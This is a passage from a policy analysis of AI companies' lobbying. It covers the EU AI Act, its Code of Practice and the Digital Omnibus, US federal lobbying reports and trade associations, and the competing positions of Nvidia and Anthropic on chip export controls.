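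An official acknowledgement, like the one Scott Wiener gave when he adopted Anthropic's amendments in California, would be better evidence of influence. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, and that it supported the Parliament's later decision to create a separate category for foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

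The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required developers of foundation models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI between January and early October that year. Companies and trade associations attended 185 of them, and civil society groups attended about one in ten. OpenAI had seven meetings. The Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI reported by senior Commission officials, 84 of them with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

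For the Parliament, the group searched the registered titles and related files of nearly 13,000 meetings for references to AI, then sorted the lobbyists by type. The search missed meetings with vague titles and many that MEPs never registered, since only those with leading roles on a law had to do so at the time. "Industry" includes European companies that buy AI as well as the American ones that build it. The gap is still far too large for the method to explain, and it shows that companies had much better access than their critics. It does not show who requested the meetings or what changed because of them.

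Businesses and their associations also supplied most of the comments on the original proposal. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) report in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* that the Commission's 2021 consultation received 303 responses, with 28 per cent from businesses, 24 per cent from business associations, 17 per cent from NGOs and 6 per cent from academic institutions.

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used consultation responses to study what businesses and other groups wanted. Every type of group supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI and preferred laxer rules. The difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the 2023 negotiations, when governments with national AI companies to protect became the main opponents of binding rules.

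The papers from Sweden show what the American companies asked governments to change. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. That exemption would have covered models used only inside the company. Both Google and Microsoft objected to disclosing copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its own wording beside each institution's draft, with reasons for dozens of changes.

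By October negotiators were considering extra duties, including outside vetting, for a top tier of "very capable" models. On 13 October, four days before the tiered plan became public, Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the plan. It may have, but Microsoft had already singled out the most capable models for licensing in its American blueprint that May. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier.

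Two young European companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, mattered as much as these papers. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring by former Meta and Google researchers, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister advising Mistral, argued that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had recently raised $500 million, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

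In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Reuters then reported that the three governments had agreed on "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

Mistral had its own reason to fear the Act, since a company of eighteen people would find compliance harder than Google would. But it also had American investors. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and a long-standing critic of EU regulation of AI, was a major investor, and Microsoft announced an investment in February 2024. The French government would have wanted a national champion without American persuasion, but it is hard to say how much of the campaign was European and how much helped American companies through a European one.

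The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that went well beyond self-regulation. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the law as a shift from reactive to proactive governance but questions whether regulators can enforce it.

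*Byte by byte*, published a few weeks before the deal on the Act, claimed that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. The deal made that claim too strong, but the companies did get some of what they wanted, since the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so a Code of Practice sets out what they mean in practice. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups commented. Signing is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that do not sign must show it in other ways.

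Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used interviews and lobbying papers to investigate the drafting of the EU AI Code. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the two groups found technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The companies with privileged access included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. By then the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the draft.

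Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) make a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They say the Commission gave a few leading American companies special access in the final weeks. The Commission had a practical reason to talk to these companies, since only a handful of developers would have to run the tests and they knew best whether the tests would work. That justifies asking them technical questions, but not letting them comment on near-final text that other participants could not see.

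*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

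The clearest change between drafts concerned discrimination. The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Meta called this draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider. The final Code names only four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others.

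The change suited both companies that wanted fewer duties and people who thought the Code should focus on catastrophes. The Code still normally requires developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, but exempts them if they cannot find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. That same summer, California legislators removed mandatory audits from SB 53.

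The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* describes the transparency chapter as a form for documenting a model. The signatories include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Google also signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI.

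Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Both companies must still obey the Act, but they cannot rely on the parts of the Code they did not sign, which offer an easier way to prove compliance.

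### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In October 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission was not considering a pause. The next month the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. According to EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*, the Commission gave unfinished technical standards as its reason. Companies use these standards to work out how to meet the high-risk duties.

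The package followed a long lobbying campaign. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with industry requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, wanted to delay the Act until at least twelve months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked for a similar delay to the high-risk duties, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act.

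The study finds two other close matches between the Commission's proposals and industry requests. The Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that the companies judge harmless. DigitalEurope had asked the EU to abolish registration. The Commission also proposed letting more companies use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems, as Google had requested.

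This side-by-side comparison is good evidence of what companies wanted, because readers can check the quotations. It is weaker evidence of what caused the proposals, because the researchers looked for requests that matched them and did not count the requests that the Commission ignored. Meta did not get the general pause it wanted, and later complained that the package fell "significantly short", according to LobbyControl. The study itself attributes one change in data protection law mainly to insurers.

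The heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission in July 2025 to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. TechCentral.ie reported in April 2026 that Mistral had presented a 22-point plan in Brussels for speeding up AI development. The standards were also late, which was a real problem, though a government that wanted to keep the original dates could have issued temporary guidance.

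LobbyControl has better evidence on access. Of the 138 attendees it counted at five workshops the Commission held while preparing the package, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's page *EU*, which collects companies' answers to such allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. CCIA declined to comment on a related study by Corporate Europe Observatory.

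According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Legislators also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

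The delay helps frontier developers less than the campaign against it suggests. It does not cover their duties as makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers benefit mainly because customers who build hiring or education tools on their models have longer to prepare, and because they get the same extra time for any high-risk products of their own.

### What the companies said in Brussels and in the United States

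The table compares European positions with American ones from about the same time.

| | In Europe | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked an MEP for "flexibility" in 2023; in April 2025 urged the EU to rethink its rules; signed the Code | Asked for a licensing agency in May 2023; in March 2025 wanted voluntary federal testing and an end to state rules |
| Microsoft | In September 2023 wanted independent experts removed from the rules for foundation models; signed the Code | In May 2023 proposed licences for the most capable models |
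| Google | In October 2023 opposed a stricter tier for the most capable models; signed the Code in July 2025 | In March 2025 asked the White House to resist foreign "checkpoints" on underlying models |
| Meta | Refused the Code in July 2025 and asked for a pause of the Act | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium on state laws in June 2025; called SB 53 a step in the right direction that September |
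| Anthropic | Signed the Code in July 2025 | Proposed a federal disclosure law the same month |
| xAI | Signed only the Code's safety chapter in July 2025 | Had supported SB 1047 in 2024; later sued over California's training-data law |

Microsoft's positions in 2023 are the hardest to reconcile. Four months after proposing that a US regulator license the most capable models, it asked European governments to delete the role of outside experts. Microsoft could argue that it trusts a specialist regulator more than loosely defined "experts", but the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory published include no request for such a regulator in Europe.

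OpenAI's 2022 paper is weaker evidence of inconsistency than TIME's headline implies, because it came eight months before Altman's testimony and concerned GPT-3, a much less capable model. The company's lobbying in spring 2023 is a better test. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the Parliament's Green group, recalled OpenAI asking her for flexibility. In the same month that Altman called for licensing in the US, which would have covered far fewer models than the AI Act, he also warned about leaving Europe. By 2025 the company's message was similar in Europe and the US. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to AI regulation, PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports. In its European plan, OpenAI repeatedly warned about Chinese influence, according to Heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*.

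xAI was the most consistent of the six on substance. On both sides of the Atlantic it accepted rules against catastrophes and fought rules on training data.

Anthropic accepted stricter requirements in Europe than it was then seeking in the United States. The Code it signed in July 2025 normally requires outside evaluators, and Anthropic did not ask Congress for such a requirement until June 2026.

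OpenAI asked California to treat signing the Code as compliance with state law, which would have left EU officials in Brussels to supervise the San Francisco company.

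## Federal lobbying reports and trade associations

US lobbying totals are easier to follow than the yearly spending ranges in the EU register, but newspapers and watchdog groups often publish different totals for the same company and quarter. This happens because they add up different sets of reports or compare figures that companies calculated under different rules.

### How a company completes a report

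Anthropic and Nvidia both filed their reports for the first quarter of 2026 on 20 April, the deadline. Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses and Nvidia (2026) reported $1,290,000. Each figure already includes payments to outside lobbying firms, which also report that money as income.

The federal lobbying report form offers three ways to calculate expenses. Anthropic chose Method A, which uses the definitions in the lobbying law. Nvidia chose Method C, which uses the part of the tax code that stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. Method B is a similar option for some nonprofits. Totals based on the tax code include state lobbying and appeals to the public, but they cover contacts with fewer executive-branch officials.

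Suppose a company spends $1 million on federal lobbying in a quarter, including $300,000 for outside firms. It also spends $400,000 on state lobbying and $200,000 on advertisements urging people to write to Congress. It reports $1 million under Method A. Under Method C, it reports about $1.6 million, minus anything it spent lobbying officials whom the tax code's definition of lobbying doesn't cover. A reader who adds the outside firms' reports to the Method A figure gets $1.3 million, which counts the $300,000 twice.

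The rest of the form lists lobbying by issue area but doesn't break down the spending the same way. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers seven areas, with 25 bills and subjects listed under "computer industry" and only one under health care. Congress.wiki, a site that ranks lobbying clients by issue, divides the spending in each filing evenly among the issue areas listed. That method would assign health care about $280,000 of Anthropic's $1.97 million for the quarter, although nothing in the report supports that figure.

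Amended reports can lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported spending $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and later corrected the figure to $920,000. Legilist, a lobbying database, lists both versions, so adding up every row overstates Anthropic's spending that year by $910,000.

### Spending by company

The largest technology companies were already spending heavily on lobbying in 2023, and most of their quarterly totals have changed little since. Meta spent $5.1 million and Amazon $4.3 million in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Two years later, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported $5.8 million for Meta and $4.4 million for Amazon. Meta was again the biggest spender among large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big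 Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Lobbying spending by Anthropic and OpenAI grew much faster, from a low starting point. Anthropic reported spending $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's quarterly spending first reached $1 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Each company still spends well under half as much as Meta.

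Figures for the early years are less certain. PowerMap (2026), a website that tracks political influence, puts OpenAI's 2023 spending at $260,000. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times figure of $380,000. Anthropic did not register its own lobbyists until March 2024, so PowerMap's figure of $280,000 for the company's 2023 spending presumably comes from outside firms' reports.

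Nvidia registered its own lobbyists in March 2025. Its reported lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Part of the increase may be due to the change in who filed, because the outside firms that lobbied for Nvidia had reported only their fees, while Nvidia's own reports can include staff costs and state lobbying.

The table gives federal totals in millions of dollars. Figures marked "Q3" cover only that quarter because no yearly total is available, and a dash marks a missing figure.

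| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 or 0.38 | 1.76 | Just under 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | — | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.29 | About 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Meta | Q3: 5.1 | — | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | Q3: 4.3 | — | Q3: 4.4 | 4.4 | — | — |
| Google | Q3: 3.0 | — | Q3: 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
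| Microsoft | Q3: 2.3 | — | Q3: 2.0 | About 2.3 | 2.69 | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI come from Issue One, a political reform group, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Most of the second-quarter figures are from Axios, and Anthropic's more exact one is from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Infobae (2026) gives the third-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Nvidia's second-quarter figure is calculated from its third-quarter figure and the 53.5 per cent rise that Infobae reports for that quarter. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated by subtracting its second-quarter figure from the roughly $5 million that Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives for the first half of the year.

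xAI's lobbying is hard to isolate because the company merged with the social network X and later became part of SpaceX, which also lobbies on rockets and satellites. Google's total depends on which companies count as Google. Axios gave $2.9 million for the first quarter, but Issue One counted $4.13 million for its parent, Alphabet, whose subsidiaries file separately, as Munis explained in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026). Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

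The large companies' totals include lobbying on issues other than AI. In 2026, Meta also lobbied on children's online safety, and Microsoft lobbied on software patents. Anthropic's lobbying is almost all about AI, but some of it in 2026 concerned the company's own disputes with the government, including one with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

Lobbying totals do not separate money spent for regulation from money spent against it. Anthropic publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium and later asked for binding safety tests, and its total includes any money it spent lobbying for those positions. The totals therefore cannot support Brendan Steinhauser's claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was speaking to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Amba Kak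 of the AI Now Institute was more careful, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Some companies spend far more on other political activity than on lobbying. Anthropic gave $20 million to a super PAC network, more than three times the $5.64 million it reported for federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

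### Why one total is $7.5 million and another is $5.8 million

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published on 21 October, put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The companies' own reports show $1.53 million, $2.11 million and $2.15 million, a total of $5.79 million, which is about $1.7 million less than POGO's figure.

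Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia used the tax code's definition while OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's. That cannot explain why two people who add up the same three reports get different totals, because each company enters one expense figure per quarter, whichever method it chooses, and the reports lack the details POGO would need to convert one method into the other. The difference in methods is, however, a good reason not to rank Nvidia above Anthropic on a difference of $40,000.

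Double counting better explains why Infobae puts Nvidia's spending for 2026 so far at $6.04 million when the company's three quarterly reports total about $4.84 million. The extra $1.2 million could come from adding outside firms' reports of the same spending. One of these firms, The Nickles Group, reported $320,000 from Nvidia over four filings, or $80,000 per filing, according to Congress.wiki. Five firms at that rate would report $1.2 million over three quarters.

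Anthropic and OpenAI also hire outside lobbying firms. Aquia Group reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings. The Revolving Door Project, a group that studies corporate influence on government, lists a payment from OpenAI to Miller Strategies in the quarter when OpenAI reported $1.02 million in lobbying spending of its own.

POGO's growth rates also suggest that it did not add up only the companies' own reports. It found that combined spending rose 23 per cent from the second quarter and 61 per cent from a year earlier. The companies' reports show rises of about 27 and 51 per cent, using Legis1's figure of $920,000 for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2025.

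OpenAI's 2025 figures contain a similar discrepancy. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent $1.8 million in the first half of the year. A year later, it reported that $2.22 million was nearly double OpenAI's total for the same period, which implies a total of less than $1.2 million. The difference is probably that only the first figure included outside firms.

So double counting probably explains POGO's higher total, though confirming this would require adding up all the outside firms' third-quarter reports. The lower figure, $5.8 million, is the better estimate of what the three companies spent. Their lobbying is growing quickly by either count.

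### The bills and subjects in the reports

In its third-quarter report, Anthropic listed AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity they use. It also listed President Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia's list included 6G networks, competition policy, quantum computing and export controls. These lists come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge.

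OpenAI's list fits what its leaders were saying that quarter, when Lehane called for mandatory safety rules and Altman discussed an antitrust exemption. But it does not show whether OpenAI's lobbyists asked Congress for the rules Lehane described, weaker ones, or preemption of state laws.

Companies also vary in how much detail they give. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists more than a dozen bills, including two on military AI and one on AI's effects on jobs. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 shows $890,000 in spending and lists subjects such as "cybersecurity" and "copyright", but no bills. Nvidia noted beside several subjects that no specific legislation was pending, but OpenAI did not, so readers cannot tell whether its lobbyists discussed particular bills.

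A company can list a bill in its lobbying report without saying whether it supports or opposes it. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both listed H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and neither stated its position. Anthropic described the bill's subject as "export controls and model distillation", which means training one model on another's output. Nvidia listed it under semiconductor trade policy. The two companies probably wanted different things from Congress, because Anthropic wants limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia loses sales under those limits.

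Other evidence sometimes shows whether a company supported or opposed a bill it lobbied on. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that an outside lobbyist's filings for OpenAI included the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power. OpenAI's 2024 letter on SB 1047 confirms that the company supported the CREATE AI Act. The same filings mention Senator John Thune's AI accountability bill, with nothing to show whether OpenAI supported or opposed it.

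Even when a company's position on a bill is known, it may still dispute one clause. It could publicly support a bill on audits while its lobbyists ask for longer deadlines or a higher revenue threshold. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that readers need a company's public statements and the relevant documents to interpret a lobbying report entry.

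The reports are more informative about who lobbies. One of Anthropic's lobbyists, Benjamin Merkel, was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. OpenAI's team includes a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman asked for a licensing agency at a hearing of one of that committee's subcommittees. One of Nvidia's lobbyists was legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul. These jobs suggest good access to Congress, but former officials may lobby for either stricter or weaker rules.

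### Associations and their members

A company can pay a trade association to lobby for it without saying anything itself. The associations in this table have worked on AI policy, but they have different members, and some do not lobby.

| Association | AI companies that have belonged or paid for it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta | Lobbies Congress, state legislatures and the EU |
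| TechNet | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Lobbies Congress and many state legislatures |
| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Google | Lobbies, mainly by appealing to Democrats |
| BSA | Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, OpenAI | Lobbies for business software companies |
| American Innovators Network | Backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator | Lobbies in the states for start-ups and their investors |
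| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Works on safety research and standards; said it would not lobby |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Axios reported that the founders created it specifically to engage with governments on AI policy, but that it did not plan to lobby. Publications and public comments are not lobbying contacts, so the Forum can use them to influence how governments test AI models without appearing in the spending totals.

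The American Innovators Network represents different interests. Its backers invest in start-ups, and it campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic and OpenAI eventually supported. Its work is evidence about Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, but not about the developers they invest in.

Members of the other associations often took a milder position than their association did, or none at all. TechNet, for example, opposed California's SB 1047, while its member Microsoft was officially neutral. Anthropic, also a member, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's dues helped fund TechNet while it was still fighting the bill, though they also funded its work on many other subjects.

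Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53 a year later, while Google, one of its backers, took no documented public position. The group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its policies, so it is unfair to treat every Chamber of Progress statement as Google's view. But Google can see what the group does and can stop funding it, so its continued support suggests that it accepts the group's work overall.

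CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA warned that the bill risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it. CCIA made the request in its own name, so this does not show whether Google, Meta and Amazon all objected or whether one company pushed hardest.

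An association's silence can also be hard to interpret. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, even though the bill then contained the preemption of state laws that CCIA wants. CCIA may have disliked the bill's audits, or Trahan's office may not have asked it for a quote.

Companies could make their lobbying through trade associations partly clearer by publishing what they pay each association for it. Nvidia publishes a list of its memberships, which include TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, one of the groups that backed the June draft of a federal AI law. A 2026 shareholder proposal, posted by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), asks Nvidia for a yearly report on its lobbying payments. Such a report would show more about how much lobbying Nvidia funds, but a company would still have to say where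 it disagrees with its associations.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA argues that preemption would save public money. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the federal savings at about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, rather than savings in the usual sense.

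The revenue estimate rests on the assumptions that differing state laws slow AI adoption, that preemption would speed it up, that faster adoption would make businesses more productive, and that the government would collect tax on the extra income. CCIA chose the adoption and productivity assumptions itself, as Broadband Breakfast points out, and no independent estimate supports them. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, the extra revenue would fall to roughly $280 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, only the $39 billion would remain.

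Federal taxes usually amount to about 17 per cent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade. CCIA is in effect claiming that state AI laws would otherwise cost the American economy about that much.

State AI laws could slow adoption by some businesses. A small company that wants to use AI to screen job applicants in ten states may delay if it has to check ten sets of rules. The frontier safety laws are much less likely to do this, because they regulate a handful of developers and place no duties on the businesses that use their models. Many other state AI laws cover subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, so they should have little effect on how quickly a company adopts AI for its accounting. Clear rules could speed up adoption if they made customers trust the technology more.

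CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which legislators enacted 131. The number introduced overstates the burden on businesses, because almost nine in ten of the bills imposed no duties on anyone that year. Businesses still have to monitor bills that might pass, but that costs much less than complying with enacted laws.

The result also depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Full preemption with light federal duties would come closest to the single rulebook CCIA argues for. The federal floor that Trahan proposed in November 2026 would leave stricter state laws in force, so it would bring less of the benefit CCIA expects. A demanding federal law could slow adoption even if every state had the same rules.

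Even an accurate figure would measure only the effect on the federal budget. When a state law prevents an AI system from unfairly refusing someone a loan, for example, most of the benefit goes to that person and hardly any of it reaches the Treasury.

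## Lobbying over chip export controls

Anthropic has publicly pressed for tighter controls on chip exports to China since at least March 2025, while Nvidia spent most of that time trying to loosen them. Their lobbying reports, however, do not show which side either company took on the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### How the controls work

Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, to slow the country's progress in AI and defence. Because the limits depend on a chip's performance, Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H20. An analyst quoted in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write-off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* estimated that the H20 had 14 per cent of the computing throughput of the H100, a high-end chip that Nvidia could not sell in China.

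To export a controlled chip, a company applies for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials look at who is buying and how many chips they want. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse applications by default, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits. They can attach conditions to an approval.

Congress has no say in these decisions, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, and licensing records are normally confidential. A company can therefore win or lose a large market depending on whether it persuades a few officials, without any vote or published text. Policy changes may also take a long time to reach customers. The bureau answered applications in 38 days on average in 2023, but by mid-2025 officials said its backlog was the worst in more than thirty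 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*.

Chinese companies can get around the controls by buying smuggled chips through other countries. Until November 2026 they could also legally rent computing power from foreign data centres that had bought the chips lawfully.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days, extending controls far beyond China. The rule capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries and left a small group of close allies mostly free to buy. Nvidia called it "misguided". Microsoft wrote in February that the rule went "beyond what's needed", but accepted the need for some security provisions.

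In its March submission to the White House, Google complained that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. OpenAI proposed keeping the rule's tiers but letting more countries into the most favoured tier if they committed to democratic principles for AI.

Anthropic asked for tighter controls in its own submission, and for agreements with the governments of the countries that buy the most chips. The submission did not name the rule (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Amodei had said in February that the rule concerned him less because it applied further up the supply chain. By the end of April the company openly supported the rule and wanted more money for enforcement, citing cases of chip smuggling. Nvidia told CNBC that Anthropic was telling "tall tales".

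The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had objected to it, but so had many of the governments whose purchases it capped, and Trump was already undoing much of Biden's AI policy.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Trump's Commerce Department at first tightened export controls on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 chip there would require a licence, because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and warned that it would lose $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. China had provided 12.5 per cent of its revenue in the quarter just ended, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*.

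In July the government reversed its decision. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip", which is hard to reconcile with the security reason the government had given in April. On 8 August Reuters reported that Commerce had begun issuing licences, two days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump. The meeting may have freed licences stuck in the backlog, but the government had promised them a month earlier.

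Nvidia and its competitor AMD also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The government would earn money by approving exports it restricted for security reasons.

### Nvidia's case and Anthropic's case

Nvidia argues that America leads when the rest of the world builds on American products. Huang said in July 2025 that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning the chips and software that developers build on. On this view, if Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will learn to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei will then have the customers and income to improve those chips and sell them elsewhere. Huang has also said that Nvidia's own lead could slip without sales to China.

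Anthropic argues that computing power is America's main advantage over China. In a post describing two possible versions of 2028, it calls on policymakers to defend this "compute advantage" by tightening export controls and closing loopholes. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is exaggerated, since most uses of a chip are harmless, but he worries that the same chips could train models with serious military uses.

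In his November essay, Amodei connects chip export controls to his call for slower AI development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He thinks a secure lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. Without the controls, his proposal to slow down would be much harder to defend against the objection that China would catch up.

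The two sides explain differently why Chinese models came so close to American ones despite the controls. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published an article calling the controls a "cautionary tale" and arguing that they may have sped up China's progress. It cites OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, where the share of Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese researchers' talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation of American models.

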